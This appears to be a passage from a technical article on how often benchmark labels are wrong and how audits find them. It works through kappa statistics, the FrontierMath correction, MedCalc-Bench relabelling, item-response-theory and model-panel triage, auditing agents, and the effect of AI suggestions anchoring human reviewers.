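The diagonal sums to 271, so pₒ is 0.903. Chance agreement is (69×77 + 117×107 + 76×78 + 38×38)/300², or 0.280, so kappa is 0.623/0.720, or 0.87. If the human consensus is right, 9.7% of the automatic labels are wrong. Treating the 300 claims as a random sample gives a Wilson interval of 6.8% to 13.5%.

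Twenty of the 29 disagreements in the table involve "partially supported", and only three are between "supported" and "not supported". The two human annotators agreed almost perfectly before they settled their differences (kappa about 0.96), so their inconsistency can't explain most of the 29.

The labels were only partly automatic, however. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each labelled all 800 claims in the benchmark, and a person settled the 320 claims (40%) on which they disagreed, either by choosing between their labels or by supplying a third. The 90.3% agreement is therefore for labels that people had already partly corrected. GPT-5-mini alone matched the final label on 638 of the 800 claims, just under 80%.

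The benchmark has two sets of automatic labels, one made by models that read the authors' replies to the reviewer and the other by models that read the manuscript. According to the paper's text, the audited claims came from the reply-based set, but according to the table's caption, the automatic labels came from the manuscript-based set. The audit must have covered the reply-based labels, because the table contains 117 automatic labels of "partially supported" and the manuscript-based set has only 93 among all 800 claims.

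The manuscript-based labels can't be nearly as close to the human consensus, because they match the reply-based labels on only 175 of the 800 claims. Even if all 175 were among the 300 audited claims, and the manuscript-based label were right on every claim where the reply-based one was wrong, the manuscript-based labels would match the consensus on at most 204 of the 300, or 68%. The true figure is probably much lower.

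The benchmark asks models whether the manuscript supports a claim, but people and models may have agreed on the labels only because they read the authors' replies in the same way, and an author can concede a point that the manuscript doesn't settle. *Peerify* cites nearly equal agreement on factual claims (90.5%) and subjective ones (90.1%) as evidence against bias in the labels, but acknowledges that models and guidelines could still share a bias. A bias that affected both kinds of claim equally would not change either figure.

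### What the MIRROR audit measured

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) is a benchmark of whether models know the limits of their own abilities and act on that knowledge. Models wrote its 5,000 multiple-choice questions, and a question was kept if at least two of three checking models chose the same answer. One author then audited 420 items from six of the experiments, using a file that hid the automatic scores.

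Wang reports 42 disagreements. Forty were parsing errors, in which the software misread a model's response, one was an ambiguous item, and one was a genuinely wrong automatic label. Counting only that label, the error rate is 0.24%. The reported agreement of 89.8% corresponds to 43 disagreements, one more than the listed causes account for. The unexplained disagreement is in the same experiment as the wrong label.

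That 0.24% isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark, because the items weren't a simple random sample of it. More than half, 220, came from one experiment on whether models notice a false premise, and the author checked every item in it. Only 50 came from the experiment that uses the question bank. One of those 50 had a genuine error, a rate of 2% with an interval from 0.4% to 10.5%.

| Part of the MIRROR audit | Items checked | Raw agreement | Kappa |
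|---|---|---|---|
| Question bank (Experiment 1) | 50 | 86.0% | 0.701 |
| Tasks combining two skills (Experiment 3) | 50 | 100% | 1.000 |
| Adapting to feedback (Experiment 4) | 25 | 100% | 1.000 |
| Resisting adversarial prompts (Experiment 5) | 25 | 100% | 1.000 |
| False premises (Experiment 6b) | 220 | 84.1% | 0.743 |
| Acting on self-knowledge (Experiment 9) | 50 | 98.0% | 0.957 |

A kappa of 1 on 25 items means that the check found no errors, but the true error rate could still be as high as 13%. In Experiment 9, an automatic cross-check flagged 54 of the 297 tasks that every model received, and an audit of 50 items is not enough to determine how many of those flags were right.

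In the audit, Wang labelled the items blind, then reconciled the disagreements in a separate pass that was not blind. One person therefore decided which disagreements were parsing errors and which were genuine mistakes. Parsing errors are grader errors, which also distort scores, and the false-premise experiment had 35 of them, or 16% of its items.

Wang also had five people label 600 items without seeing the automatic labels. All five agreed on 85.5% of them, and their Fleiss's kappa was 0.851. This agreement shows people can apply the labels fairly consistently, but it doesn't measure how often the automatic labels are wrong. The benchmark's documentation warns that checking by several models doesn't remove every wrong answer, and advises users to verify a sample themselves before relying on the questions.

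### FrontierMath: from 7% to 42%

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, shows how far off a first estimate of the error rate can be. Its labels are human ones, since expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems and answer keys. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, usually a large integer or a complicated exact expression, and a script checks it.

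When Epoch AI first released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of problems had a fatal ambiguity in the question or a mistake in the answer key or checking script. According to *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), by October 2025 Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems, but it assumed an error rate of 10% to be safe.

Across all the runs Epoch AI had collected, models had solved 165 of 290 problems (57%) at least once. It estimated that with repeated attempts by the same models, this share would level off below 70%. After allowing for the assumed 10% of faulty problems, it concluded that about 20% were probably out of reach for those models. As a check, it drew ten problems that no model had solved and ran GPT-5 on each of them 100 more times. GPT-5 solved none, which could mean that the problems were too hard or that their answer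 keys were wrong.

In May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The group believed that most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review before publishing new scores. The corrected version came out on June 12. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists these changes:

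| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Sampling luck can't plausibly explain the difference between 7% and 42%. If 42% of problems are faulty, a random sample of 30 would contain two or fewer faulty ones (about 7%) only about once in 50,000 samples. More likely, the early checks missed most of the errors. By the formula for imperfect reviewers, checkers who catch one error in six would report a rate of 7% when the true rate is 42%.

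Reviewers can easily miss that many errors on such problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical", and a reviewer who reads a proof without solving the problem independently can overlook a mistake that changes the final integer. By 2026, models could solve many of these problems, so reviewers probably had alternative solutions to compare with the key. The 2% figure from October 2025 was even weaker evidence, because it counted errors that had already been found. Most of the problems are private, so few outsiders could report mistakes.

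Different definitions of an error may explain part of the gap, but Epoch AI's descriptions of "fatal" and "critical" errors suggest similar definitions. Even the 42% figure includes only the errors that reviewers found, and they may have missed some.

Epoch AI reports higher scores for all models on the corrected version, with similar rankings. The basic formula predicts this if w is close to zero, as it should be for long integers and exact expressions, because each original score is then about (1 − e) times the corrected one. With 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 faulty, a true lead of four points would have appeared as about 2.3 points.

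When the corrected version came out, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. By the same formula, it would have scored about 50% on the original Tiers 1–3.

The correction also changes how to interpret the forecast. If no answer to a faulty problem could match the answer key, the highest possible score on the original Tiers 1–3 would have been 57%, which is also the share of problems that models had already solved at least once. The match is partly coincidence, because a solver could sometimes guess the intended reading of an ambiguous question. Even so, many of the problems that seemed too hard for the models of 2025 may have been faulty.

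### Why a suspicious sample can't give the overall rate

In May, Epoch AI's review had flagged about a third of the problems, roughly 117. The final count was 147, so the first set of flags missed at least about 30 faulty problems, and more if some of those flags were mistaken. Neither the share of items a filter flags nor the share of flagged items that turn out to be wrong is the error rate for the whole set.

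Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and a filter flags 100 of them because several strong models disagree with the key. Reviewers check all 100 and find 50 wrong labels. Another 18 labels are wrong among the 900 unflagged items. The error rate is 50% among the flagged items and 6.8% overall. The filter was chosen to find errors, so the items it flags aren't representative of the benchmark, as with the ImageNet images that Guo filtered. For the same reason, the error rate among the 50 contested MedCalc-Bench items that Ye and colleagues examined can't be used as an estimate for the whole benchmark.

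Checking only the flagged items gives a minimum error rate. If 100 of 1,000 items are flagged and reviewers find 50 of those labels wrong, at least 5% of all the labels are wrong, provided the reviewers are right. Estimating the total also requires checking a random sample of the unflagged items. If reviewers checked 200 of those and found four wrong, the estimate for the whole benchmark would be 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 2%, or 6.8%.

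## Choosing which labels people should check

A random sample shows how common wrong labels are, but it is a slow way to find them. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a reviewer reads about twenty items for each error found. Triage means using automatic signals to choose which items people check first. Its precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong, and its recall is the share of all wrong labels that it flags. Reviewers learn the precision as they work through the flagged items. To learn the recall, they also have to check unflagged items, which few audits do.

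### Confident learning

Before language models could judge labels directly, auditors used a classifier trained on the dataset itself to choose which labels to check. Northcutt and colleagues used one such method, confident learning, to find images with suspect labels in their 2021 study of how label errors affect model rankings.

The method starts with cross-validation, so that the predictions for each item come from a copy of the classifier that never trained on that item's label. *Confident Learning* (2019) then sets a threshold for each class, equal to the classifier's average predicted probability of that class across the items labelled with it. An item counts as a likely member of a class if its predicted probability for that class reaches that class's threshold.

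Suppose the classifier gives "cat" an average probability of 0.90 on photos labelled "cat", and "lynx" an average of 0.60 on photos labelled "lynx". These averages are the thresholds for the two classes. A photo labelled "cat" that scores 0.35 for cat and 0.65 for lynx passes only the lynx threshold, so it counts as a likely lynx. A single cut-off of 0.90 for every class would miss it. A blurred photo whose probability is spread over many classes reaches no threshold and doesn't count towards any class.

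The method estimates how many labels are wrong by comparing the likely classes with the given labels. It then flags that many items, starting with those where the classifier's score for another class most exceeds its score for the given one.

Northcutt and colleagues applied this to ten image, text and audio test sets whose labels came from crowd workers or automated collection. They showed each flagged item to five crowd workers, checking only a random sample of the flags in the two largest sets, and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers said it fit the item. On average across the ten sets, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags, ranging from 15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 90% for AudioSet, a set of sound clips. The confirmed flags include some ambiguous items on which the workers reached no majority. False alarms included unusual pictures with correct labels,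 such as an airplane photographed from inside its cockpit.

Northcutt and colleagues had people check only the items that their filter flagged, so the average error rate of 3.3% they reported is a minimum. On ImageNet, they confirmed errors in 5.8% of the images, while the more thorough relabelling that Guo used gave a rate of 11.1%. The two rates are based on different definitions of an error, but the gap suggests that the filter missed many wrong labels.

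### Disagreement among a panel of models

Confident learning needs a fixed list of classes and a classifier trained on them. Recent audits of language benchmarks use ready-made models instead. Nahum and colleagues gave four language models four differently worded prompts, averaged the probabilities the models assigned to each answer, and flagged an item if the answer with the highest average differed from the label.

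The panel's average also served as a measure of its confidence. When the panel was more than 95% confident in a different answer, over two thirds of the disputed labels were wrong. Its less confident objections were far less reliable. On PAWS, a set of paraphrase pairs, the panel disputed 22.5% of the labels, but only 6.2% of all the labels proved wrong. A builder with little expert time can therefore review the most confident objections first.

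A simpler version counts how many models disagree with a label. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) used it in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* to audit a test of identifying which dictionary meaning a word has in a given sentence. The test's 4,917 labels came from people, and a linguist had corrected them in 2022. Eight variants of GPT-5.5 answered every item, and an item went to human review if at least six of them disagreed with its label. This flagged 363 items, or 7.4% of the test.

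Three professional lexicographers then chose a meaning for each flagged item without knowing which one was the existing label. A meaning became the new label only if at least two of them chose it. This changed 211 labels. Another 56 items were removed from the benchmark because the lexicographers could not agree or because at least two of them thought no answer was possible. They upheld the original label on the remaining 96, so about 74% of the panel's flags were justified.

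The six-vote rule determines how much time reviewers spend. Lowering it to five votes would have added 59 items to the queue, and including every item with any dissent would have produced a pool of 867. The lexicographers found 267 faulty items, so the error rate of the whole test is at least 5.4%.

### Item response theory

Counting votes gives a weak model's disagreement with a label the same weight as a strong model's. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates each test taker's ability and each question's properties together. If a question has a wrong answer key, the best students tend to lose the point, while some of the weaker ones gain it by guessing.

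Land and Bikel looked for this pattern in the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. They described the chance that a model matches the key by

P = c + (d − c) σ(a(θ − b))

θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a controls how sharply the chance changes with ability, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The chance is close to c for a very weak model and close to d for a very strong one. On a four-option question with a correct key, c might be 0.25 and d should be near 1. If the key is wrong, d falls towards 0, because stronger models more reliably choose a different answer.

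Land and Bikel first estimated each model's ability from items on which better models do better. They then held those abilities fixed and fitted the curve to each item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. An item looks suspicious if the curve with d = 0 fits the answers better, and they ranked items for checking by the size of the difference. Estimating d directly worked less well because most estimates were clustered at 0 or 1, which gave little basis for ranking.

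GPT-5.4 judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious items to have wrong labels, after reading other models' arguments for and against each label. Land and Bikel read the top items themselves and found that GPT-5.4 caught many real failures but sometimes upheld a label when both answers were acceptable.

Much of the benefit comes from relying on the strongest models. Ranking items by how often the ten strongest models disagreed with the answer key gave a precision of 91.5% in the top 200, compared with 73.5% when all models counted equally. The curve-fitting method also needs a large panel of models. Its precision in the top 100 was 98% with all 114 models, 85% with 15, and 71% with seven, slightly below the 75% that the simple ranking achieved with seven.

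The whole queue contained 874 items, and GPT-5.4 classified 81% of them as mislabelled or as having no single best answer. It classified about 3% of the roughly 18,000 unflagged items the same way. By that count, the queue contained only a little over half of the faulty items.

The method can also flag a correct label on a hard question if weak models guess at random and strong models choose the same plausible wrong answer. It flagged six of 165 items on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions vetted by experts, apparently for this reason.

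Stanford AI Lab describes a related approach that doesn't need curve fitting. Models that do well on a benchmark should usually do better than weaker models on each question, so a question on which they do worse is suspect. Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks and confirmed up to 84% of them as flawed. On GSM8K, different statistics of this kind flagged different flawed questions, and none flagged them all.

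### Agents that audit the task itself

All the methods so far look only at answers. An auditing agent, a model that can open files and run commands, examines the question, the answer key and the grading code. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) presents one called Auto Benchmark Audit.

One agent downloads a benchmark's files and arranges them in a standard format. A second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, inspects each task for faults in the instructions, the software environment and the grading. It rates each fault as major or minor, cites the file that shows it and suggests a fix. In static mode it reads only the task. In trajectory mode it also reads records of other agents' earlier attempts, which can reveal faults that appear only when the task runs.

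In static mode, the system flagged major faults in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues checked 56 of these major findings by hand, fully confirming 73% and at least partly confirming 91%. They also fully confirmed 92% of 25 findings made in trajectory mode on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks.

They could also estimate recall on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2, because its maintainers had independently proposed a set of repairs. The system had found 14 of the 21 faults behind those repairs, or 17 counting partial matches. This is better evidence than a count of confirmed flags, since the maintainers' list did not depend on the system. The evidence is still incomplete, because the maintainers may have missed faults too.

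Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Scores should rise if the removed tasks reject correct work, but they would also rise if the auditor mistook hard tasks for faulty ones, so the increase doesn't prove that the flags were right.

The precision figures for these methods are hard to compare, because each audit used a different judge and a different cut-off.

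| Method | Items flagged | Flags confirmed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident learning | The estimated number of wrong labels | 51%, averaged over ten datasets | Five crowd workers per item |
| Panel of four language models | Confidence above 95% in another answer | Over two thirds | Two experts |
| Eight GPT-5.5 variants | At least six dispute the label | 74%, including removed items | Three lexicographers |
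| Item response theory | The 200 most suspicious items | 95% | GPT-5.4 |
| Response statistics | The 50 most suspicious items per benchmark | Up to 84% | Human experts |
| Auditing agent, static mode | Major faults | 73% in full, 91% at least in part | Manual review |

The precision of flags also depends on how many errors there are to find. On MNIST, only 15% of the flagged labels were wrong, so a reviewer read about seven images for each error. But reading images at random would have taken several hundred per error, because 15 errors were confirmed among the 10,000 images.

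### The MedCalc-Bench audit, step by step

The MedCalc-Bench audit combines an auditing agent, a panel and a human review. In MedCalc-Bench, a model receives a patient's notes and must produce a medical score, such as a measure of bleeding risk. The labels depend on the GPT-4 extraction and scripts described earlier, and on GPT-3.5, which matched the notes to suitable questions. The scripts cover 55 calculators, and the test set has 1,047 items.

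Ye and colleagues began with a preliminary check to see whether a larger one was worthwhile. They gave an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the notes, the question, the original label, the extracted facts and a description of the scoring rule. The agent could search the web for the rule, and they told it to flag a label only if it could describe a clinically meaningful problem. They ran it five times on each item and counted a label as a likely error if at least four runs flagged it, which happened for 279 items (26.6%). A physician selected seven of the flagged cases to read and agreed with the agent on all of them, but such a small, hand-picked sample is weak evidence about the rest.

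They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro recompute the scores from the notes and question alone, so that the old label couldn't anchor it. The model could look up rules, run code for the arithmetic, and answer "N/A" if the notes didn't contain enough information. A new label generally required at least four of five runs to agree, though three were enough if a fourth came close. This produced new labels for 887 items and left 160 unresolved.

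The new label differed from the old one by more than 5% on 220 items and was "N/A" on another 66, together 27.3% of the test set. Ye and colleagues call this a minimum because the unresolved items, which are probably harder, may contain more errors. But the figure depends on the new label being right whenever the two differ. The similar total from the first check supports it only modestly, since the same model did both jobs.

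In the last step, three physicians, all among the paper's authors, checked 50 of the items where the two labels were furthest apart. They divided the items by specialty and computed each score themselves, in most cases without seeing either label. A label counted as correct if it was within 5% of the physician's score, or within one point for whole-number scores below 20. The new labels agreed on 37 of the 50 items and the old ones on 10.

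The new labels were therefore much better on the contested items, but the physicians still judged 13 of the 50 to be wrong. They found ten of the old labels correct. If a fifth of the old labels were also correct across all 286 disputes, about 22% of the test set would be shown to have wrong labels, rather than 27.3%. The real share could be higher or lower, because the 50 items came from the largest disagreements and 160 items remain unresolved.

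Ye and colleagues used the physicians' answers as the final labels for those 50 items. Where an error came from a consistent misreading of a scoring rule, they also revised the unreviewed labels that depended on that rule. They then graded four frontier models on the 887 items with both the original and the revised labels. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% with the original labels, 16 to 23 points lower than with the revised ones.

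The gap is about as large as expected from the label counts. The two keys disagree on 286 of the 887 items, so a model that matched every new label would score about 68% on the old key. The model that scored 69.4% must have matched some of the old labels that the audit rejected.

Running one model five times protects against random slips, but all five runs can misread a scoring rule in the same way. A tested model that shares the misreading would then gain credit under the new key. Scores on the 50 physician-labelled items avoid this problem, but 50 items are too few to separate models that perform similarly. Only one physician scored each item, so the audit doesn't measure how often a second physician would have given a different score. The 887 items also leave out the cases Gemini couldn't settle, so the new scores are for an easier test than the full benchmark.

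A second audit checked the scripts that had computed the labels. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) compared all 55 calculators with published medical sources and found more than 20 errors. In one script, a misspelt variable name removed the points for liver disease from every patient who had it. Fixing that typo can correct a whole group of labels at once, whereas a reviewer reading individual items might treat each wrong label as a separate mistake. Checking scripts can't reveal facts that GPT-4 misread in the notes, though. Some of the audit's corrections also replace an older version of a medical formula with a newer one, and an answer based on the older version isn't necessarily wrong.

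### How much reviewing triage saves

To measure the effort saved, researchers can take a dataset in which people have already checked every item, replay the review in different orders, and see how quickly the labels improve. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba et al., 2026) does this with two datasets that pair English sentences with first-order logic formulas. People wrote the formulas in FOLIO, and GPT-4 wrote those in MALLS, though MALLS's creators describe the test portion as checked by people.

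Two reviewers with backgrounds in mathematics or computer science checked FOLIO's 275 validation items and the first 100 test items in MALLS. They found faults in 42.5% of the FOLIO items and 42% of the MALLS items. The FOLIO rate is high partly because some items are whole stories of about six sentences, and one bad formula makes the item count as wrong. Correcting the answer keys changed models' measured accuracy by up to 23 points.

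For triage, a language model receives the sentence, its formula and the meaning of each symbol. It answers "yes" if the formula is right, "no" if it is wrong, or "?" if it is unsure or the sentence is ambiguous. When it answers "no" or "?", it also proposes a replacement. People review malformed outputs first, then the "?", "no" and "yes" groups in that order. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model, gave the best results.

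The simulated reviewer in this experiment corrects every faulty item it reaches. With the model's help, 90% of FOLIO's formulas were right after the reviewer had covered 20% of the items. For MALLS, 5% was enough. Reviewing the original datasets in random order took 76% in both cases. (An earlier version of the paper, with lower counts of wrong formulas, gave 24% for FOLIO and over 70% for unguided review.)

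If a share e of the labels are wrong and people check a random share h, the share still wrong is e(1 − h). Reducing the share of wrong labels from 42.5% to 10% therefore requires h = 1 − 0.10/0.425, or about 76%.

Checking labels in a better order can't explain all of the reduction in human checking. Even with a perfect list of the wrong formulas in FOLIO, people would have had to correct 32.5% of the items to get 90% right. The reviewer reached 90% after checking only 20% because the model's replacements had already repaired many of the others. At least 12.5 percentage points of the improvement in accuracy on FOLIO, and at least 27 on MALLS, came from replacements that no person had checked.

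A fairer test of the ordering compares it with random review of formulas that the model has newly written for every sentence. Random review had to cover 61% of FOLIO and 29% of MALLS to reach 90%, so using the verdicts still saved a lot of work. But these conditions are favourable. A real reviewer would miss some errors, and Brunello and colleagues chose the best model and dropped the weaker prompts after seeing results on the same data. They recommend trying the method on a small checked sample before using it on a new dataset.

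In a test on 213 student-written logic formulas that instructors had already verified as correct, the model's rewriting made up to 5% of them wrong. On a dataset with few errors, automatic replacement could do more harm than good unless people check the changes.

The amount of review needed also depends on how accurate the labels must be. To reduce an error rate from 8% to 1%, reviewers have to find seven of every eight wrong labels. Item response theory and Auto Benchmark Audit caught roughly half to two thirds of the known faults in the audits above. Gemma's verdicts did better on FOLIO and MALLS, where more than 97% of the items marked "yes" were right, but people would have had to read the other half of each dataset to benefit fully. Combining signals can help because different signals find different errors.

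### Why checking only failures inflates the score

Developers who doubt a benchmark often start by checking the questions their own model got wrong. This is an efficient way to find label errors that lowered the model's score, but it misses errors that raised it. If the model's answer matches a wrong label, the benchmark marks the answer correct, so nobody checks the label.

In the notation used earlier, a model's score against a fully corrected key is (1 − e)a + ec. If people correct only the labels that the model failed to match, its score is higher by ew, which is the label error rate times the chance that the model repeats a wrong label.

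In this invented example, a benchmark has 1,000 items and 100 of its labels are wrong.

| | Items | Correct under the old key | Correct after checking only failures | Correct after checking every item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key right, model right | 810 | 810 | 810 | 810 |
| Key right, model wrong | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Key wrong, model right | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Key wrong, model repeats the key's answer | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
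| Key wrong, model gives another wrong answer | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 840 | 900 | 870 |

The partial check raises the score by six points, twice the true correction, and finds only 70 of the 100 wrong labels. If the developer then uses the revised key to compare models, other models that answered the remaining 30 items correctly are still marked wrong on them.

Krohn-Grimberghe's estimate of the best possible score on MedCalc-Bench could miss faulty labels because it involved checking only the items that two models had both failed. GLM-4.6V, a mid-sized model, answered 902 of 1,100 items correctly, and GPT-5.2-Thinking solved 140 of the remaining 198. Krohn-Grimberghe examined the last 58, attributed 19 to faults in the key or grading and 10 to ambiguity, and added all 29 to the 1,042 solved items to reach an optimistic bound of 97.4%. Nobody re-examined the 902 items that GLM-4.6V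 passed. The models had also received the benchmark's own scripts as instructions, so a model that followed a faulty script could match a faulty label.

Panels of models create a similar bias. Nahum and colleagues' experts looked only at labels the models disputed, and each label had two possible values, so every correction changed the answer key to match the panel. On the corrected key, GPT-4 rose from third to first of nine systems, while DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model trained on the datasets' own labels, fell from second to eighth. Part of that change is probably real, since DeBERTa-v3 had learned from labels with the same kinds of errors, and GPT-4o, which was not on the panel, also improved. But the audit couldn't find mistakes the panel shared with the original labels, so the true gains for language models may be smaller, and the reported error rates of 6% to 21% are minimums.

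Philippov and colleagues acknowledge the same bias towards language models in their corrected word-sense test. To gauge its effect, they checked whether models outside the panel's family, including one released after the triage, also gained from the corrections. This check can show whether the corrections favoured GPT-5.5 in particular, but it can't detect errors that all the models share.

A random control sample can show how many wrong labels triage missed. Reviewers check some of the items that triage did not select, in the same way as the flagged ones and preferably without knowing which are which. In the invented example, suppose they draw 200 of the 840 items that the model passed and find seven wrong labels whose answers the model had repeated. At that rate, about 29 of the 840 items were wrongly counted as correct, which lowers the score from 90% to roughly 87%. The 95% Wilson interval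 for seven in 200 runs from 1.7% to 7.0%, so even this small sample shows that 90% is too high, though the corrected score could be anywhere between about 84% and 89%.

Philippov and colleagues cite a 2020 audit of TACRED, a test of extracting relationships from text, that checked a control sample as well as the examples where its models disagreed with the labels. In the MedCalc-Bench audit, the old and new labels agreed on 601 items, and no physician checked a random sample of them. If GPT-4 and Gemini misread the same notes in the same way, the old and new labels for those items are both wrong.

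## Carrying out the review

Whoever runs a review must decide whether reviewers see the existing label, how many reviewers read each item, and who settles disagreements. These choices affect which wrong labels the reviewers catch.

### Blind answers and shown labels

In a blind review, each reviewer answers the item without seeing its label, and someone then compares the answer with the label. The physicians in the MedCalc-Bench audit mostly worked this way. Blind review takes about as long as labelling from scratch. Reviewers' mistakes produce mismatches too, so someone has to examine the mismatches before changing any labels. Showing the label saves much of that work, but the reviewer may anchor on it.

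*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measures anchoring among pathology experts who gave one estimate on their own and another after seeing an AI's advice. It scores how far each expert moved towards the advice, from 0 (no change) to 1 (full adoption), and the average score was 0.51. At that average, an expert who first said 40 and then saw advice of 60 would end up near 50. The experts moved towards the advice whether or not it improved their estimate.

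Reviewers who see a label before giving their own answer may shift towards it, which can hide a wrong label. Suppose the right value is 100, the label is 108, and a label passes if it is within 5% of the reviewer's answer. A reviewer who answers 100 without seeing the label rejects it. A reviewer who sees the label first and moves halfway towards it answers 104 and accepts it.

Whether anchoring makes the final labels worse depends on how accurate the reviewer is. Suppose 8% of the labels are wrong, and a reviewer working alone would get 5% of the items wrong. If the reviewer adopts the shown label in half of all disagreements, the final error rate is 6.5%, the average of the two, and the reviewer rejects only half as many wrong labels as they would alone. A weaker reviewer, who would get 15% wrong alone, ends up at 11.5%, which is still worse than the 8% from leaving the labels untouched.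 Reviewers who see the label can beat both the label and their own unaided answers only if, when the two disagree, they adopt the label more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

### An experiment with 410 annotators

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how suggestions affect labels. They preregistered their hypotheses and hired 410 crowd workers. In the main experiment, the workers read quotes from community conversations in New York and marked which of 20 themes applied, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each of 200 quotes, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

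A control group saw only the quotes. Three other groups also saw themes that GPT-4 had suggested. One of these groups saw a plain list, one saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and one saw the suggestions already highlighted on the answer form.

| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested themes that at least three of five workers chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
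| Suggested themes that at least four chose | 24% | 56% to 65% |
| Suggested themes that all five chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the workers' labels | 0.47 | 0.79 (plain list) |
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of GPT-4's labels that the workers also chose with the share of the workers' labels that GPT-4 also chose. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so the whole gain of 0.32 came from the change in the answer key. When Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, supplied the suggestions, its score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

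Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. Workers with suggestions reported more confidence in their answers, but they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the control group. They were no faster, though they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. The suggestions also changed the results. Workers found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 quotes without suggestions and in 19 with the plain list.

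The experiment can't show that the assisted labels were worse, because there was no independent answer key, unassisted workers often disagreed with one another, and GPT-4 may have pointed out themes that they had overlooked. But the suggestions probably led workers towards an interpretation that the models share, since GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (0.62) more than either agreed with unassisted people. A benchmark built from the assisted labels would then overrate both models. Schroeder and colleagues note that domain experts might resist suggestions better than crowd workers do, though the pathology result suggests that expertise helps only to a limited extent.

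Suggestions also make reviewers look more consistent. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), five people reviewed AI-made video advertisements with the findings of judge models on screen. One reviewer marked 59% of scenes as faulty, close to the other reviewers' 64%. When this reviewer and one other later worked with the findings hidden, this reviewer marked far fewer scenes than the other. Agreement between people who saw the same suggestion is therefore weak evidence that the suggestion was right.

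The five reviewers accepted 75% of the judge's findings about how the product looked. On different scenes, which other people had labelled blind, only 46% of such findings matched the labels. The reviewers may have trusted the judge too much, but their scenes probably also contained more real faults, since the judge flagged 70% of them, compared with 47% of the blind-labelled scenes. Nobody had labelled the reviewers' scenes blind, so the two explanations can't be separated.

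### When suggestions help

Other studies found that people do better with a model's help. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether cases met the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can grant when a defendant doesn't respond. Unassisted reviewers did worse than the AI assistant on every requirement. Reviewers who saw its recommendations did better than the assistant alone on most requirements. They followed some wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and correct advice helped them more than wrong advice hurt them.

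*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows how much such a result can depend on the answer key. In the experiment, 51 high-school students without medical training looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays twice, 28 days apart, once with an AI classifier and once without. In the AI session, students recorded a diagnosis before seeing the classifier's and could then change their own.

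Baltay and colleagues first scored the students' answers against human readers' labels from the public repository that supplied the images. By those labels, accuracy was 60.4% without the AI and 65.3% with it. Because students had recorded their first answers, the researchers could also count how many answers the AI's advice changed. It turned 184 wrong answers into right ones and 59 right answers into wrong ones.

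A radiologist and two trainees then graded the same 50 images without seeing any earlier labels, and judged 23 of them too uncertain to classify. On the other 27, the students scored 78.4% without the AI classifier and 80.8% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant in the main analysis. Most of the apparent benefit had come from the 23 uncertain images, where the classifier, which had been trained on labels from the same repository, moved students towards the repository's labels.

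The advice still did slightly more good than harm on the 27 clear images, improving 61 answers and spoiling 40. Assuming every change was towards the classifier's answer, students adopted that answer in about 28% of disagreements when it was right and 17% when it was wrong. So they could tell good advice from bad to some extent, and kept their own answer most of the time. Recording a first answer may have helped, but the experiment had no group that saw the advice from the start, so it can't show this directly.

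The same order of work suits label checking. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that classifies what texts reveal about their speakers, annotators saw a model's output only after making their own judgement. The output sometimes included labels they had missed, such as "vegetarian" for an Italian remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian. A reviewer who answers before seeing the label keeps most of the benefit of a second opinion, and the first answer can still be used to estimate the error rate.

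If reviewers must see the automatic label from the start, the form can at least make them less likely to approve it without thinking. In *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a system for evaluating AI applications, reviewers see a model's candidate label but must choose a label from the full set of options, because an "approve" button would encourage them to accept labels without checking.

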